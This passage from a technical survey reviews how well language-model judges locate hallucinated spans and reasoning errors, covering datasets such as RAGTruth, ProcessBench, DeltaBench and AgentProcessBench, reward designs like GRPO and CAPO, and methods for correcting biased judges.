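Repeated mistakes probably explain the low SpartQA score. Gemini-1.5-Flash gave the same answer in all five runs on 93.75% of the SpartQA questions, but 52.7% of its answers in the main results were wrong. If both figures describe the same questions, the model gave the same wrong answer five times on at least 46% of them. A consistency check is unlikely to catch such errors, because the other attempts give the same wrong answer.

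A fully blind judge has a similar problem if it has learned the same misconceptions as the model it is judging. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges missed errors caused by weaknesses they shared with the model they were judging. A judge from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but models learn from much of the same public text, so both can still pick up a misconception that is common in it.

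## Tests against human-marked spans in document-based text

Most human-marked spans are in summaries, answers and descriptions that a model wrote from a document, so researchers have tested judges mainly on these texts. Like a chain of thought, such a text can be checked against a source of truth, and its errors are in particular places. But it contains far less reasoning, so judges' scores on these texts are only indirect evidence of how well they locate hallucinated spans in chains of thought.

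### How annotators marked RAGTruth

Much of the evidence comes from one fairly old dataset, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama-2. The models summarized news articles, answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, and described restaurants and bars from a data record with customer reviews.

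The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field, and saw the source next to the responses. They marked each hallucinated span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. Two people labelled each response independently, and large differences went to a third review. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans. In the final labels, 43.1% of responses contain a hallucination.

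Under RAGTruth's rules, a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't mention it, even though it may well be true. An extra tag lets users leave such spans out. A description is also wrong if it treats an empty field in the record as a "no". Nguyen and colleagues' context judge exempts general world knowledge, so it would miss some of RAGTruth's spans just by following its instructions.

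Early judges were much better at detecting hallucinations than at locating them. On RAGTruth, GPT-4-turbo, prompted without fine-tuning, had an F1 of 63.4 out of 100 for deciding whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 28.3 for marking the hallucinated characters, with a precision of 18.4. A Llama-2-13B that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset reached a character-level F1 of 52.7. Researchers still use RAGTruth, though not always for spans. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, scores only whole answers.

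### Rewarding a judge for its spans

Su and colleagues found on RAGTruth that reasoning helped mainly when they could keep the best of several attempts. The model could sometimes produce a good list of spans, so in October 2025 they used reinforcement learning to make it do so more often.

During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each text. The reward for an attempt is its F1 against the human spans, or 1 if the text is clean and the attempt marks nothing. A method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each attempt with the others on the same text:

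advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. An invented example with one clean text, one faulty text and four attempts at each shows the problem with this:

| Text | What the attempt marks | Reward | Advantage | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing (two attempts) | 1 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
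| Clean | Some phrase (two attempts) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Faulty | Nothing | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Faulty | The wrong phrase | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Faulty | A little of the error | 0.2 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Faulty | More of the error | 0.4 | +1.51 | +1.51 |

Over both texts, attempts that mark nothing have an average advantage of +0.37, and attempts that mark something average −0.22. This is because an empty list is exactly right for a clean text, while a marked span in a faulty text is usually only partly right. The model therefore learns to mark less. Su and colleagues found this pattern on all three RAGTruth tasks. As training went on, precision stayed high while recall fell.

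Lowering the reward for clean texts, say from 1 to 0.5, doesn't help because dividing by the standard deviation brings the advantages back to +1 and −1. Su and colleagues' correction, Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), instead multiplies the advantages for clean texts by 0.5. In the example, that shrinks the two averages to +0.03 and −0.02.

These are the average scores over the three tasks:

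| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 71.2 | 42.2 |
| o3 | 43.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.3 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2 | 32.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to reason | 26.2 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAPO | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary fine-tuning | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
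| Qwen2.5-14B, CAPO | 61.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |

CAPO recovered some recall but lost a little precision. Most of the improvement over the untrained model, though, came simply from having labelled examples. Ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning raised the 7B model's score from 16 to 50, and reinforcement learning with CAPO scored about six points higher. For the 14B model, the difference was three points.

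GPT-5 found more of the human-marked text than any other judge, but 70% of what it marked was outside the human spans. Some of that may be due to different definitions of hallucination. The prompt doesn't define the term, so GPT-5 had no information about how RAGTruth treats empty fields or true facts that the source omits. The fine-tuned judges had thousands of examples to learn this from. Also, 696 of the 900 summaries in this test set have no human-marked span, so anything a judge marks in them lowers its precision.

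There is some evidence that definitions matter this much. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, removed the detailed guidelines from a prompt for marking errors in texts written from data. Llama 3.3's F1 fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. A fairer test of GPT-5 would have given it RAGTruth's guidelines. GPT-5 and o3 have since had several successors, so a small trained judge may no longer beat the best general model.

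Su and colleagues also trained a 7B judge on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, where it still beat QwQ, Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini. The judge had therefore learned more than the wording of one task, though all three tasks use the same annotation rules.

Their claim that the trained judge's reasoning is genuine and faithful has weaker support, because it rests on a single example. In that example, the judge correctly marks "catering services" as hallucinated in a description of a restaurant whose record lists no catering. The judge's reasoning describes the phrase as inconsistent and possibly a typo or misinterpretation, but never mentions that catering is missing from the record.

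### LEMON's audit of its judge

RAGTruth has no responses from newer models, so Bar-Shalom and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B mark spans in the responses of three of them, using RAGTruth's own judging prompt. In an audit published in October 2026, they read the first ten test responses for each model and task, 90 in all. Adding up the three models gives these totals:

| Task | Responses | Spans marked | Spans per response | Responses with no span |
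|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 30 | 35 | 1.2 | 17 |
| Answers to questions | 30 | 76 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Descriptions from data | 30 | 109 | 3.6 | 0 |

All 220 spans matched the text at their recorded positions. This was guaranteed because the program had already discarded any quotation it couldn't find. The result does not show how many quotations were discarded or whether the judge placed the boundaries sensibly.

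The judge did best on summaries. It caught a response that turned B.B. King's 30 Grammy nominations into "15-time Grammy winner", and it marked only the three invented details in a sentence about an airline worker. On the other two tasks, it often marked statements that the source supports. It flagged cheese and cooking spray in a recipe that lists both, and it flagged a restaurant's free Wi-Fi and outdoor seating although both were in the record. Sometimes the judge listed a span and then withdrew it in its explanation, but the program ignored the withdrawal. This may have affected 49 of the 2,967 spans in the full test set, or 1.7%.

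Bar-Shalom and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough for training, that most errors were false alarms, and that clear misses were rare. They don't count either kind of error, so the audit gives no precision or recall. They also saw the judge's spans and explanations while reading each response, so they could easily have missed errors that the judge missed.

RAGTruth's human labels offer a rough check on the judge. The judge marked at least one span in 28 of 30 answers to questions (93%). Human annotators did so in 52% of the answers from Llama-2-7B, the worst of the original six models on that task. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse, so the judge may have raised many false alarms on answers. It also marked all 30 descriptions, but this is less suspicious because the annotators had marked 95% of Llama-2-13B's descriptions.

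### Mu-SHROOM and graded disagreement

Mu-SHROOM, the 2025 contest that Huang and colleagues entered with their three mapping methods, used answers in a range of languages that models had generated from their training alone. There was no document to check the answers against, so a judge had to rely on its own training or search for evidence.

The contest had two measures because annotators often chose different spans. One was intersection-over-union between the characters the system marked and those the annotators marked as a group. The other was the correlation between the system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. Suppose three annotators all mark a wrong year and one of them also marks the month. A judge does well on correlation if it gives the year a probability near 1 and the month about a third. Intersection-over-union requires it to either mark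 the month or leave it unmarked.

*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vazquez and Mickus, 2025) lists high disagreement between annotators and differences in how much models hallucinate in each language among the task's main challenges. The system in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) imitated a group of annotators by having one model propose spans and three others vote on them with probabilities. Approximate matching then aligned the spans with the text. The system ranked first in Arabic and Basque and second in German, Swedish and Finnish.

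### How well people agree with each other

A judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people agree. Kasner and colleagues compared six models with people on three tasks. In one, crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. On this task, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mostly agreed with the crowdworkers at least as well as two people agreed with each other.

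Propaganda techniques in news articles were harder to mark. Expert annotators agreed with each other at 0.31 on gamma, a measure that gives credit for near misses and corrects for chance. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.16 against the experts' labels.

The crowdworkers made many mistakes on the data-based texts, so reaching human agreement there is limited evidence that a model annotates well. The researchers found 45% of 108 crowdworker annotations fully correct, compared with 49.5% of 216 model annotations, though half of those came from the propaganda task. Both samples drew equally from every error category, so they overrepresent rare categories.

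In the same check, model annotations that the researchers considered correct overlapped with the human ones by only 51% of characters, or 24% if the error category also had to match. A test that treats the human spans as the truth can therefore badly underrate a judge.

Translation is the best-measured case. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, used a dataset in which annotators had marked every text in three separate rounds. They compared the rounds with each other and with four models, and published these F1 scores in October 2026:

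| What counts as a match | Person and person | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans that overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Overlapping characters | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Overlapping spans, major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Overlapping spans, minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

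The models did nearly as well as people on major errors but much worse on minor ones. DeepSeek and Qwen ran without reasoning and GPT-OSS ran with little, so their best possible scores may be higher. People also disagreed about which passages had no errors, with an F1 of only 0.10.

### Reading a score against human agreement

An example from Niu and colleagues shows how two annotators can find the same error but mark spans that hardly overlap. The source passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for good pictures, with the best between 24 and 30. The response recommends "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The human span is that whole 58-character phrase.

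A judge that marks only "20 and 32 weeks" gets an F1 of 0.41 on this response, and one that marks only "best" gets 0.13. Both have found the mistake, since changing either the weeks or "best" would fix the sentence. The two judges would get an F1 of 0 if scored against each other, because their spans don't overlap.

Disagreement about where spans start and end is probably not the main reason for low scores. In the translation data, agreement between people was 0.43 when only matching characters counted and rose only to 0.51 when any overlap was enough. The two measures work somewhat differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of boundaries. Even with the lenient measure, people often marked errors that someone else did not mark at all.

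A judge can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other, so agreement between people is not a strict ceiling, though researchers sometimes treat it as one. In the faulty jar chain, suppose one annotator marks the misread 6 and the seven days, while another marks the seven days and the bad subtraction. If we count whole errors instead of characters, their F1 with each other is 0.5. A judge that marks all three errors gets 0.8 against either annotator, losing points only for the error that the annotator missed.

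A judge can also exceed human agreement without being more accurate, by learning the habits of the people who labelled its training data. A score near human agreement therefore shows that the judge is about as close to an annotator as another annotator would be, but not whether it makes the same mistakes. For the judges trained on RAGTruth, the 78.8% agreement on spans is only a loose reference point, because a consistency rate may not be comparable to F1 and a third review settled the largest differences. Still, it suggests that an F1 of 58 leaves room for improvement.

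### What may not carry over to reasoning

RAGTruth's category of subtle baseless information includes details that a model inferred from the source. That makes sense for a summary, which should stick to the article, but a chain of thought consists largely of inferred details. For example, a solver has to work out that there are 96 jars, which the jar question never states. A judge that learned to apply RAGTruth's rule too literally could mark every intermediate result in a correct solution as a hallucination. To avoid this, it has to check whether a claim can be derived from the source rather than just look for a matching sentence.

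Chains also contain hypotheses. A chain might begin, "Suppose the shop sells every day; then it would need 70 jars", and then reject the idea because the word in the question is "weekday". The supposition contradicts the question, but it isn't an error. Summaries and restaurant descriptions seldom contain hypotheses, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a judge can distinguish a hypothesis from a claim.

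Reasoning chains can also be much longer than the responses in RAGTruth, which average 131 words and reach 632 at most. A reasoning model can write thousands of words on one problem. This gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, and the judge may have to use a value from many pages earlier.

An annotator can usually check a sentence in a summary against the article without considering the sentence before it. A judge can therefore do well on document-based text without deciding how to treat an inherited error such as "12 × 6 = 72".

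## Tests against human-marked steps in reasoning

Human annotators usually label reasoning errors by whole step. In first-error localisation, the judge returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. If numbering starts at 0, the right answer for the faulty jar chain is 0, the line with the misread 6. A judge that answers 2 has found a real error, the seven selling days, but gets no credit.

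A judge that returns a step number doesn't have to copy any text, and its answer can be checked directly against the human's. But a step number locates the error less precisely than a quotation. A step in an olympiad solution can be a long paragraph, and a judge that picks the right paragraph may have objected to the wrong part of it.

### Why the labels stop at the first error

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models to maths problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Because models break their lines in different places, the researchers removed the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B insert new ones between complete steps. It also changed the content in under 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

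The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions, which the judges don't get. Three people labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more people labelled it, until three had given the same answer. This process removed about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. The remaining set therefore lacks many of the hardest cases, and scores on it probably overstate the judges' accuracy.

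One problem asks for the angle between 0° and 180° that has the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but step 2 then uses a false identity, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), to get cos(−28°). Step 3 validly rewrites this as cos 28°, but the angle is already wrong. The label is 2 because that is the first wrong step, so annotators don't have to decide whether step 3 is right. Annotators who disagree about whether a valid step based on an earlier error is itself wrong can still give the same label, which is the main reason Zheng and colleagues stop at the first error.

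A judge could be very good at finding first errors and still leave most of a bad chain unmarked. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests judges on reasoning about audio, gives separate scores for finding the first error and finding all of them.

The labels also don't record what kind of error a step contains. Zheng and colleagues' definition of an error is broader than hallucination and covers false calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications. REVEAL, a dataset by Jacovi and colleagues, is more informative here because it labels factual support separately from logic.

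### Scores on ProcessBench

The benchmark's F1 differs from the one for overlapping spans. It combines E, the share of faulty chains for which the judge names the right step, with C, the share of correct chains for which it answers −1:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

A judge that always answers −1 has a C of 100% and an E of 0, so its F1 is 0. These are some of the original results, in percent:

| Judge | E, hardest part | C, hardest part | F1, hardest part | F1, average of four parts |
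|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 74.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7 | 68.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.2 | 65.6 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.6 | 90.9 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 90.5 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 19.0 | 96.3 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

*The hardest part consists of problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level dataset.*

The weaker judges in this table mostly failed by accepting faulty reasoning chains. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted nearly every correct solution but located fewer than a fifth of the errors.

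Zheng and colleagues call QwQ competitive with GPT-4o, but the comparison wasn't even. The open models each made eight attempts, and the majority answer counted, while GPT-4o made only one. With a single attempt, QwQ's average falls to 49.1, well below GPT-4o's 61.9. (Both single attempts always took the likeliest next token, a setting that can suit reasoning models badly.)

Lee and Hockenmaier also cite this benchmark for the finding that 51.8% of correct answers had invalid reasoning, a figure that applies only to its Omni-MATH problems. The share was 32.2% on the other olympiad-level part, 18.8% on MATH (competition problems) and 3.5% on grade-school problems. A judge prompt that treats a correct answer as strong evidence of sound reasoning is therefore fairly safe for problems like the jar puzzle but unsafe for olympiad mathematics.

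It is hard to say how well current models score. In a comparison published in November 2026, *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) still lists o1-mini's 87.9 as the highest score, but every general-purpose model it includes dates from 2024. Current models are far better at mathematics and would probably do better. *OPV* (2025) reports F1 scores for a newer open model, gpt-oss-120b, of between 75.7 and 92.2 on the olympiad problems from OlympiadBench, depending on the set-up. Those scores combine precision and recall, so they can't be compared with o1-mini's.

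### Long chains from reasoning models

ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, but reasoning models write far more. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a dataset for testing judges on this longer text. It has 1,236 chains from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The chains average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246.

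Labelling every line of such a chain would take too long, so the researchers split each chain at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. A chain has on average 16 sections of about 280 tokens each. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees marked whether each section was useful, introduced a new strategy, contained reflection or contained an error. For each error, they also gave the step where it began, an explanation and a correction.

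The judges had to list every faulty section, not just the first. He and colleagues computed an F1 for each chain and averaged the results:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |

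This ranking is nearly the reverse of ProcessBench's, where o1-mini was far ahead of GPT-4o. o1-mini's precision and recall are equal here, so it probably didn't just name the first error and stop, which should have made its precision much higher than its recall. The longer chains, the wider range of subjects and the request for a full list could all have contributed to the reversal. All of these judges are old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that success on short solutions did not carry over to long ones.

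Chain length seems to have been part of the problem. The prompted judges did best on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000. Process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution, varied less with length because they process one section at a time, but their scores were lower overall, with a best F1 of 29.2.

Judges found calculation errors most easily and strategy errors least easily. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 of 36 on the first and 23 on the second. This complicates another of He and colleagues' findings, that models are worse at judging their own chains than other models' chains. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, 36%. But only 3.1% of the errors in its chains were calculation errors, compared with 17.9% for QwQ, so its chains may be harder for any judge. To show that DeepSeek-R1 is worse at finding its own mistakes, the researchers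 would have to compare it with other judges on the same chains.

Long chains also make the first error harder to define. A reasoning model often tries an idea, drops it and continues, and a judge that reads only up to the current step can mistake the detour for an error. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a process reward model. Without the later steps, the model located the first error in 49.2% of cases and chose the wrong step in 37.6%. When they added the later steps, the share of wrong locations fell to 15.7%, largely because the model stopped penalising detours.

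The benefit of seeing later steps hardly shows on ProcessBench. The largest version of the judge has an average F1 of 75.8 there, compared with 74.3 for GenPRM-7B, a smaller judge that doesn't see those steps. This may be because ProcessBench's solutions come from models that seldom backtrack.

### Agents that use tools

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) applies the test to agents, which search the web, call functions or talk to customers to finish a task. The dataset has 1,000 records of agents' work, with 8,509 labelled steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid link to a page that no longer loads.

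Fan and colleagues also treat inherited errors in the opposite way to Nguyen and colleagues' maths judge. Once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or starts an unrelated sub-task. Under this rule, "12 × 6 = 72" in the jar chain would count as an error.

They scored judges in two ways. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge and the human gave the same label. First-error accuracy is the share of records in which both put the first −1 on the same step, or neither gave one. These are the averages for some of the 20 judges, in percent:

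| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, minimal thinking | 78.3 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

Much of the gap between the two columns could come from how the scores are calculated. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and makes a mistake at step 4 that ruins every later step. The human labels steps 4 to 10 as wrong. A judge that labels only steps 5 to 10 as wrong scores 90% on step accuracy and zero on the first error. The rule on inherited errors widens the gap, because a judge can get credit for a long run of wrong steps without locating the first one.

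As a further explanation, Fan and colleagues suspect that the damage from an early mistake is easier to see than the mistake itself. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Longer thinking did help Gemini much more with first errors (10.8 points) than with steps in general (3.3 points), which would fit a task that requires tracing a problem back to its origin.

They also describe first-error accuracy as consistently lower than step accuracy, but their own results include exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better on first errors than on steps, and on the search questions Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.6% on first errors and 34.6% on steps. A judge that never flags anything gets full credit for every record without an error, so it can get a fairly high first-error score without finding any errors.

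The best judge, Gemini, reached a step accuracy of 81.6%, which is close to what people achieve. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, but both had seen labels suggested by three language models, which may have made them agree more often. A separate group labelled 100 of the records without suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, though this figure and Gemini's come from different samples.

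Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and judges often marked them as correct (+1). The value of a search, for instance, may depend on what the agent does with the results several steps later. Both judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely also gave +1 too often overall, so they were prone to miss an error or detect it late.

The rule on inherited errors can affect how useful the labels are. In one experiment, a judge's labels helped pick the best of eight attempts at a web research question. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode as the judge, the chosen attempt was right 64.2% of the time under the original rule and 50.9% when the judge rated each step independently. With thinking off, independent ratings did slightly better, 52.8% to 49.1%. The percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, so the differences would be seven questions and two questions.

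### Stricter on long and late steps

An overall score doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes fall evenly across a chain. Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, had GPT-5-mini rate 594,690 steps from PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions in which people labelled each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. (The paper's settings list the judge's version as gpt-5.4-mini.) The judge saw the earlier steps and rated each new one as sound or unsound. It was too strict overall, and much stricter in some places than in others:

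| Steps | Number | Sound, by humans | Sound, by the judge | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 characters | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50 to 100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100 to 200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200 to 500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |
| First fifth of the chain | 169,941 | 89.7% | 92.4% | +2.7 |
| Second fifth | 134,252 | 92.3% | 88.3% | −4.0 |
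| Third fifth | 127,571 | 92.3% | 82.0% | −10.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 114,709 | 91.2% | 74.1% | −17.2 |
| Last fifth | 48,217 | 92.1% | 59.9% | −32.2 |

The gap was about the same for the 188 steps longer than 500 characters as for steps of 200 to 500 characters. So the judge under-rated steps over 200 characters by about 30 points and shorter ones by 7 to 10, although people found long and short steps about equally sound.

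The evidence that a step's position affects the judge's error is stronger than the evidence that its length does. Only 3% of steps are longer than 200 characters, and long steps tend to come late in a chain, so some of the length effect may be due to position. In a sample of 1,000 steps, the judge's error had a correlation of −0.25 with position and only −0.03 with length. Position also mattered among steps of the same type. The judge under-rated calculations by 2.5 points in the first fifth of a chain and by 34.4 points in the last fifth.

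The largest gap, 43.9 points, was for late steps that restate something, such as "Thus the answer is 42." The judge was too lenient on steps that check earlier results when they came at the start of a chain (+13.7) and too strict when they came at the end (−30.2). Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the judge's scepticism builds up over a chain, or that the judge confuses the soundness of a step with the correctness of the final answer. The second explanation would fit the late restatements, but they didn't test either.

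A judge with this bias would mark too many errors near the end of every chain. It could also make a model that writes longer steps look less reliable than one that writes short ones, even if people found their reasoning equally good. The bias isn't common to all judges, though. On the 1,000-step sample, GLM-5.2 under-rated steps by only 1.4 points overall, compared with 7.8 for GPT-5-mini, and its errors correlated about half as strongly with position.

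The researchers counted neutral steps as unsound, which affects all of these figures. Zheng and colleagues counted them as correct when they trained a model on the same dataset. Counting them as correct here would raise the human rate of sound steps and make GPT-5-mini look even stricter.

Another experiment shows how much a judge relies on the earlier steps in the chain. When the researchers replaced those steps with five similar labelled steps, mostly from other problems, GPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped from 76.6% to 55.0%. Restoring the earlier steps alongside these examples recovered 14.9 points. The examples seem to have distracted the judge, since accuracy was still lower than without them.

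### Correcting a biased judge

Murugaboopathy and colleagues tried two corrections, both of which need human labels for a sample of steps. The first is a message to the judge. It states how far the judge's ratings differ from the human ones, for instance that it accepted 83.1% of steps when the true rate was 91.3%, and that it was too hard on calculations, checks and late steps. The judge then rates new steps with this message in its prompt. On the 1,000-step sample, the results were:

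| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound steps caught, out of 84 | 18 | 17 |
| Sound steps flagged by mistake, out of 916 | 144 | 76 |
| Accuracy | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| Average of accuracy on sound and on unsound steps | 52.9% | 56.0% |

After the correction, the judge raised about half as many false alarms and caught almost exactly as many errors. The share of its flags that were right rose from 11% to 18%. It still missed four fifths of the unsound steps, and a judge that accepted every step would have had an accuracy of 91.6%. The last row, where guessing would give 50%, shows that the judge had become more lenient but hardly any better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

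Adding detail to the message did not improve accuracy. A message with only the overall gap raised accuracy to 85.3%, while one that also described types and positions reached 84.1% in the same test, a difference within the noise. A correction written for one judge may not suit another. GLM-5.2 became more accurate after receiving the message written for GPT-5-mini, but its overall bias grew from 1.4 to 2.3 points. To limit such damage, the researchers skip the correction for judges with little bias and undo it if a fresh set of labelled steps shows no improvement.

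The second correction is statistical and leaves the judge alone. It is called design-based supervised learning, and it replaces each rating with a corrected value:

corrected value = m + (b / π) × (Y − m)

Here *m* is the estimated probability that a person would call the step sound. A small model, trained on the labelled sample, computes it from the judge's rating and the step's type, position and length. *Y* is the human label, 1 for sound and 0 for unsound. *b* is 1 if the step has a human label and 0 otherwise, and π is the share of steps with human labels.

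To apply the formula to an average, suppose a researcher has 10,000 steps and people label 500 of them, chosen at random. *m* averages 0.88 over all the steps. Among the 500, people call 92% sound but *m* averages 0.89, so *m* is 0.03 too low. The corrected rate is 0.88 + 0.03 = 0.91. Because the labelled steps are a random sample, a poor model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues used the method to estimate how a step's type, position and length relate to its soundness, and compared the results with those from the full set of human labels. With 200 labels, the method's average error was 0.84. That was far below the 6.09 from the labels alone, but slightly above the 0.79 from the judge's raw ratings, which used no human labels. Correcting the ratings was clearly worthwhile with 1,000 labels, which reduced the error to 0.34. With 2,875 labels, the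 labels alone did slightly better than the method, with an error of 0.24 compared with 0.33.

The estimated probabilities also helped to choose between several solutions to the same problem. Picking the solution with the highest average step rating gave the right answer 15.2% of the time with the judge's raw ratings, 28.9% with the probabilities and 27.5% with human labels. The probabilities likely beat the human labels because they break ties. The human labels mark every step as sound in many solutions, so those solutions all get the same average.

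The statistical method can correct an error rate or a comparison between groups of steps, but it is little help in locating the error in a particular chain. For a step without a human label, it gives only a probability, calculated only from the judge's rating and a few features such as the step's length.

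## What studies have measured with judge-marked reasoning

Researchers also use judge labels as data, for instance to estimate how often models hallucinate or to follow what happens to false claims during training. The judge's mistakes then affect the results, by an amount that depends on the question being studied. A judge that misses half of all false claims is unsuitable for counting them, but it can still collect enough of them for an experiment.

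### False claims that models learn from themselves

Atmakuru and Goyal used a judge in both ways. They tested whether models memorise the false claims in their own reasoning when training rewards only the final answer. They trained six open models with reinforcement learning on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles. The models had already been trained on the QuALITY texts and had to answer from memory, while the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had access to the texts.

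The experiment followed each false claim through training:

1. The model writes eight chains for a question. The researchers pick one at random from those with the right final answer, and the judge extracts a false claim from it.
2. GPT-4.1-mini turns the claim into a multiple-choice question. The false claim counts as the right option, and GPT-4.1-mini makes up three others.
3. Nine saved versions of the model, from the start of training to the end of the first pass through the data, answer this question.
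4. The memorisation score is the share of later versions that pick the false claim, minus the result (1 or 0) for the last version before the model trained on the chain.

Suppose that between saved versions 3 and 4, a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona. If version 3 doesn't pick Arizona but three of the five later versions do, the score is 3/5 − 0 = 0.6, or 60 points.

The average score was 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false claims about questions that the models never trained on. Claims from chains with wrong answers, which training discourages, averaged about −0.2 points on QuALITY and −2.0 on TriviaQA. The reward therefore seems to cause the memorisation, and the models didn't just grow more confident in everything they had written.

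On QuALITY, the models already picked their own false claim 61% to 80% of the time before training on it, partly because the true answer was never among the options. Atmakuru and Goyal read 200 TriviaQA questions and found the true answer among the options in 39. On those 39, choices of the true answer fell from 27 to 15 over the first pass, and choices of the false claim rose from 8 to 14.

Memorisation was strongest on hard questions. The training method, GRPO, may explain why, since a chain's advantage depends on the other chains for the same question. If only one of the eight chains is right, its advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = 2.65. If seven are right, each has an advantage of 0.38. A false claim in the only correct chain is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a chain that is among seven correct ones.

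### Which labels the researchers checked

The study used several kinds of label, and the evidence for them differs a good deal:

| Label | What the judge checked against | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted false claims, QuALITY | Article | Spot checks while refining the prompts |
| Extracted false claims, TriviaQA | Web search | 98% of 200 were false |
| Claim retracted or kept, TriviaQA | The chain, plus a web search for the facts | 87% right for retracted claims, 91% for kept ones |
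| Every sentence, QuALITY | Article | Spot checks while refining the prompts |
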